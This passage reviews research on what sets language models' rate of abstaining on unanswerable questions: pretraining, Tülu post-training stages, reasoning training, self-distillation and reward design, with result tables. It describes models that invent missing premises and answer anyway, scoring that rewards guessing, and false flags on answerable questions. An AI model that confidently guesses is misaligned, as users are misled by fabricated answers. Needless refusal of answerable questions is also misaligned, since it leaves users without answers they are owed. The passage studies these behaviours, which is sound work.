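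Results for small models suggest that a token's starting probability can matter. In the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the newly added IDK token started with a probability so low that the computer rounded it to zero. This caused very large changes during training, and at the worst point none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. In the 410-million-parameter model, the starting probability was less than 5 in a billion, but still high enough to avoid the problem. An ordinary Japanese phrase would have a less extreme starting probability than a newly added token, but the failure shows that two models can respond differently to the same training because their starting probabilities differ.

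### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have pretrained models on different texts, fine-tuned them identically on unanswerable questions and compared their flag rates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples, describes even the effect of fine-tuning data on abstention as underexplored.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) is the nearest substitute for a direct test. It gave small models either balanced or imbalanced pretraining, then fine-tuned them to refuse one of two tasks, copying the first item of a sequence or copying the last. The experiment varies pretraining and then teaches the same refusal, but a model can recognize a forbidden copying task without checking whether any information is missing.

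Another experiment varies familiarity but not pretraining. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) describes teaching a model invented facts, some in many wordings and others in few or none. The method then changes the training labels for questions about the less familiar facts to "I don't know". Researchers could use this to control how familiar a fact is to a model, but the method also changes the fine-tuning labels.

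Researchers already have tools for the missing experiment. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses biographies of invented people, so researchers can control exactly which facts appear and how often. *LMEnt* (2025) provides models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters and an index of where more than 7 million entities appear in the 3.6 billion tokens they were pretrained on. But models this small may be too weak at reading comprehension for questions about documents, as the two small rinna models were.

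To test whether examples of people not knowing an answer make a model readier to flag, researchers could pretrain several models on the same biographies plus question-and-answer threads. Some replies in the threads would say that the person didn't know, and half of the models would get versions with those replies replaced. All the models would then get the same fine-tuning, with several seeds for both stages. If the "don't know" replies increase readiness, the models trained on them should flag more questions, both answerable and unanswerable.

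For now, familiarity signals have the strongest causal support. Ferrando and colleagues found them in base models and changed whether a chat model abstained by strengthening or removing them, but they didn't test whether different pretraining texts produce different signals. Sulem and colleagues found some causal support for reading skill, but their extra training used labelled sentence pairs rather than ordinary text. Cohen and colleagues showed that a different training objective can make a model abstain, but this doesn't explain differences between models that all learned by ordinary prediction.

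It is plausible, but not established, that fact coverage and examples of not knowing affect how readily a model flags questions. For OpenCALM and weblab, a shortage of such examples is a more promising explanation than fact coverage. It could account for why the models flagged few questions even though they picked which ones to flag better than chance, and the answers were supposed to come from the documents, not from facts learned in pretraining. But the developers' lists of training texts don't show how often people in those texts admit to not knowing something.

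## How much do later training stages set the rate?

Post-training can change how often a model flags unanswerable questions by tens of percentage points, even with the same pretraining. On *AbstentionBench*, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different post-training had average recalls of 51% and 66%. Post-training is therefore a serious rival to pretraining as an explanation for the differences among released models. It explains less about JDocQA, where eight of the nine models had no instruction tuning before all nine were trained on the same examples.

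### The share of abstention examples

The share of training examples that show the model abstaining is the simplest thing for a developer to change. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied this share while teaching new facts to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The facts described invented natural disasters of the 2030s, so the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

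Each example paired two responses to a question, and training made the model favor one of them. If the training facts covered the question, the favored response was a reasoned answer, and the other was a wrong answer or an unnecessary abstention. The favored response was to abstain if the question concerned an event outside the training facts or a detail missing from them, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane.

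When the share of abstention examples rose from 10% to 50%, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by "nearly 53%" and accuracy on the other questions fell by 6.2%. Zheng and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points, but they appear to be. The other abstention rates they report for this set-up are all multiples of 1/70, and a rise of 52.9 points would mean that the model flagged 37 more of 70 unanswerable questions. The accuracy test had 353 questions, and a fall of 6.2 points would mean 22 fewer correct answers.

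If right answers and correct flags each earn one point, training on the larger share of abstention examples raises the total score when more than about 10.5% of the questions are unanswerable. JDocQA's test set is just above that, at 12.2%. But raising the share of abstention examples also lowered the share of examples that discouraged unnecessary abstaining, so the experiment changed two things at once.

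How the examples are mixed can matter even more. Zheng and colleagues combined their own examples with a general set of preferred and rejected responses, and trained the model on the two sets in different orders:

| Order of training | Accuracy on the invented events | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching sets at every step | 89.5% | 2.9% |
| Invented events first, then general | 85.6% | 70.0% |
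| General first, then invented events | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| Switching sets in blocks of 100 steps | 77.9% | 82.9% |

The researchers suspect that switching at every step diluted the abstention examples too much. Elsewhere they give 82.9% for the order in the second row, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the difference between 2 and 58 flags out of 70 is far too large to be sampling error.

Training on ordinary text can also nearly eliminate abstaining. The original model abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable questions. After Zheng and colleagues trained it for ten passes through 90 invented news articles about the disasters, using only next-token prediction, it abstained on 1.4%. The articles may have made the disasters familiar enough to suppress abstaining, as familiar names did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This training is very different from pretraining, but the result shows that next-token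 prediction can change the rate without any examples about abstaining.

In JDocQA, the share of unanswerable examples was the same for every model, so it can't explain the gaps between them. But mixing in unanswerable examples does have an effect, which is a reason to take differences in training settings seriously as a possible explanation.

### One base model, stage by stage

Tülu 3 is an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. It follows the typical sequence of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions with checkable results. The institute released a copy of the model after each stage. Kirichenko and colleagues tested these copies alongside the Llama 3.1 base models the recipe started from and Meta's own Instruct versions.

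The table gives each version's average accuracy, followed by its average recall on unanswerable questions.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42% / 44% | 50% / 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% / 43% | 70% / 57% |
| After preference tuning | 74% / 53% | 79% / 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% / 51% | 79% / 66% |
| Meta's Instruct version | 70% / 66% | 74% / 64% |

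The base models already abstained on nearly half of the unanswerable questions. In the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 23 points and left average recall almost unchanged. Preference tuning then raised recall by 10 points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by 2.

Tülu's post-training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's recall on questions with missing context, a loss that the averages don't show. These questions include those from SQuAD 2.0 and are the most similar to those in JDocQA. Recall on them dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions of this kind. Post-training can therefore make a model more likely to abstain in general but less likely to abstain when a document lacks the answer.

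The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a dataset that also supplied some of the test questions. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap complicates the comparison.

### Reasoning and thinking

Training a model to reason can lower recall much more than Tülu's last stage did. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were made from:

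| Model | Accuracy | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report that recall fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second, an average of 24. Recall also fell on mathematics and science problems, which reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing part of a problem and then solved it.

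As Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but it flagged a smaller share of the unanswerable problems in one mathematics set and no larger share in another. Expressions of uncertainty were more common in its reasoning than in its final answers, which fits the earlier evidence that models detect more unanswerable questions than they flag.

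Reasoning models do not always have low recall. OpenAI's o1 had a higher recall than s1.1, at 66%, with the same average accuracy of 80%. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models without significantly increasing the share of wrong flags.

Switching thinking on can also lower recall, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Without retrieved passages, Thakur and colleagues found a significant drop in eight of 13 models, averaging 14 points across those eight. Premise denials most often replaced the lost abstentions, so the result depends on how the scoring rule treats them. With retrieved passages, the effect varied by model.

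Recall also changed when models could request up to two more rounds of passages if they judged the first five insufficient. Average recall across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube when it had only the first passages, but after further searches it answered using a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube. Neither training stage explains changes like these, because the models' parameters stayed the same.

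### Ten steps on one problem

Very little extra training can reverse the tendency to answer anyway. In *AbstentionOPSD*, the only training problem was the one about the price of a phone call with the initial rate left out. The method works as follows:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model and give it a two-sentence instruction to answer the question if the information allows it and otherwise abstain.
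2. Have the original model produce 32 responses to the problem without that instruction.
3. At each token of those responses, compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to the next token, and adjust the original model to bring its probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has had ten updates.

The training makes the model behave as if it always had the instruction, without anyone supplying a correct answer or labeling the problem as unanswerable. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen3.

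| Model | Right on answerable problems | False-flag rate | Recall on unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 84.7% | 0.3% | 53.5% |
| With the instruction | 82.6% | 0.6% | 69.6% |
| After ten steps | 83.8% | 0.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| With the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| After ten steps | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 92.1% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
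| With the instruction | 90.0% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| After ten steps | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable problems. Qwen3-4B therefore correctly flagged 158 more problems and gave 12 fewer right answers. It wrongly flagged 11 answerable problems, which could account for nearly all of the drop in right answers.

Whether the training example lacked information mattered more than its subject. After the same training on a version of the phone problem that included the initial rate, Qwen3-4B's recall was 45.8%, slightly lower than before training. Five training examples that lacked information but contained no mathematics raised it to 76.7% on average. Not every unanswerable problem helped, however. Two on which the original model and the instructed copy hardly differed gave almost no improvement, with recalls of 47% and 49%.

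The instruction alone produced most of the improvement in the two larger models, so they could already recognize unanswerable problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B still answered more than 40% of the time when its reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise. Training reduced that rate almost tenfold. *AbstentionOPSD* reports that classifiers fitted to the original model's activations detected missing premises about as well after training as before. The training mainly changed the model's threshold for flagging a problem as unanswerable.

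### What the reward encourages

Reinforcement learning increases the probability of responses that score well, so the scoring can unintentionally discourage abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving no points for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Suppose a model is unsure about 100 questions and each guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 20 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a developer choosing between two versions by test score would keep the one that guesses.

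The same thing can happen within training. One common method generates several responses to a question, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, so an abstention can never score above the average. If eight responses contain one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the average is 1/8, and the abstentions become less probable along with the wrong answers. If all the guesses are wrong, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from them.

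*Abstain-R1* uses this method with a different reward. It first applies supervised fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 worked examples, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. A right answer earns one point. "I don't know" earns 0.3 points on an unanswerable problem, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing, but loses one point on an answerable problem.

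A penalty *m* for a false flag changes the earlier decision rule, in which *q* is the probability that a problem is unanswerable and *s* the chance of being right if it is answerable. If the model can explain what is missing, flagging earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*m* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*s*. Flagging therefore pays when

***q* > (*s* + *m*) / (1 + *s* + *m*).**

If a model's *s* is 50%, the threshold is 33% without a penalty and 60% with a one-point penalty. The table shows how different rewards and training stages affected the results.

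| Version | Right on answerable questions | False-flag rate | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Full training, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Full training, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Full training, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

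Removing the one-point penalty made the model much more likely to flag both answerable and unanswerable questions. Its threshold for flagging (the criterion, *c*) fell from 0.18 to −0.29, while its ability to tell the two kinds apart (sensitivity, *d′*) stayed at about 1.3. The version with the smaller penalty fits this pattern less well, because its recall was lower than that of the version with the larger penalty. Chance differences between training runs might explain this.

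The final model was 8.4 points more accurate than the original model on answerable questions, while the version trained without unanswerable questions was 18.7 points more accurate. Learning to flag therefore reduced the improvement by about 10 points.

The high recall also transferred only partly to other tests. The main test questions came from the same datasets as the supervised fine-tuning examples. On Abstain-QA, a separate test, recall rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and accuracy and false flags barely changed. A prompt with five solved examples, one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's recall on the main test from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training.

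### Objections to the scoring argument

Rewards can clearly change the rate, but it's less clear that they explain why current models guess. Tülu's reinforcement learning used the kind of checkable answers that the argument is about, and recall fell by only one or two points. The much larger drops in R1 Distill and s1.1 came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, so the other two models may have learned its behavior, but that would be an indirect effect of the reward.

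Base models also miss many unanswerable questions before any reward training. The Llama 3.1 base models answered more than half of them on *AbstentionBench*. *Abstain-R1* cites a different theoretical explanation by Guo and Li (2026), in which overconfident errors persist because the most efficient use of a model's limited storage includes them. If that is right, a better reward might reduce the errors users see without removing their cause.

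Even if the scoring argument is correct, it better explains why models generally tend to guess than why they differ. Developers are judged on much the same public tests, so the incentive alone would push their models in the same direction. Developers may respond to it differently, for example by adding many examples of abstaining or none. But a reward for guessing can't explain why OpenCALM and weblab flagged fewer questions than the others, because neither had been through this kind of training.

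### The same later training, different results

Experiments that vary later training show that the rate is easy to change, but they don't explain why two base models in JDocQA ended up with different rates after the same later training. Investigating that difference requires comparing different models given the same later training.

The recall of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differed by 5 points before both went through the same three stages of the Tülu recipe, and by 15 points afterwards. After Meta's own post-training, the same two base models were only 2 points apart, with the 8B model ahead. These results suggest that a base model doesn't add a fixed amount to the final rate, and that the gap between two models depends on the combination of base model and later training.

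*AbstentionOPSD* reports a similar result. The same ten training steps raised recall by 39 points in Qwen3-4B and 38 points in Qwen3-8B, but by only 11 points in Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest model had the highest recall before training and the lowest after it. Its overall score fell from 80.4% at the fourth step to 73.1% at the end, so the gap would have been smaller if training had stopped earlier. The models in both comparisons differ in size, so the gaps cannot be attributed to their pretraining text.

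*From Reweighting to Rewriting* comes closer, because its four models come from three developers. Two are versions of OLMo2, one is a version of Qwen3.5 and one is a version of Gemma 3, and they have between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers estimated which fine-tuning examples most influenced abstaining. They then replaced the responses in 2.5% of the examples with abstentions and repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order.

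Rewriting the influential examples raised recall in all four models, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect. The size and timing of the increase from rewriting varied. Rewriting the examples that seemed to favor abstaining often caused a large early rise that then faded. Rewriting those that seemed to discourage it tended to work more slowly, and in some models the effect was still growing late in training. Gemma 3 did not follow this pattern.

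*From Reweighting to Rewriting* suggests that such variation "may reflect differences in pretrained data mixtures". Onami and colleagues suspected the same thing, and this experiment doesn't settle the question either. The four models differed in size and design as well as pretraining text, and their fine-tuning wasn't identical because the researchers chose the influential examples separately for each model.
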